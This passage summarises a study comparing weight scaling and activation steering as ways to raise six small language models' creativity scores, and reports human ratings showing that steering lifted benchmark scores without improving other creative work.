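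Researchers can also try to strengthen an ability. *CreativityNeuro* compares two ways of making six small models more creative. The first multiplies the weights that matter for creative instructions but not for ordinary ones. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, calculated from the difference between its high-scoring and low-scoring DAT answers. Both methods raised the models' DAT scores to about the 94th percentile among humans.

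Then 720 people rated the models' answers on two other tasks, thinking up unusual uses for objects and designing game-show challenges. Changing the weights made the answers more original on average, by 0.36 standard deviations for the unusual uses and 0.40 for the challenges. Activation steering had no reliable effect, even though it had raised DAT scores just as much.

Each model was compared with itself, so differences in general capability between models can't explain this result. It shows that a model's DAT score can rise without its other creative work improving, especially when the intervention uses DAT answers. The DAT may still predict which of several ordinary models writes best, but a higher score after such an intervention is poor evidence that the model has become more creative.
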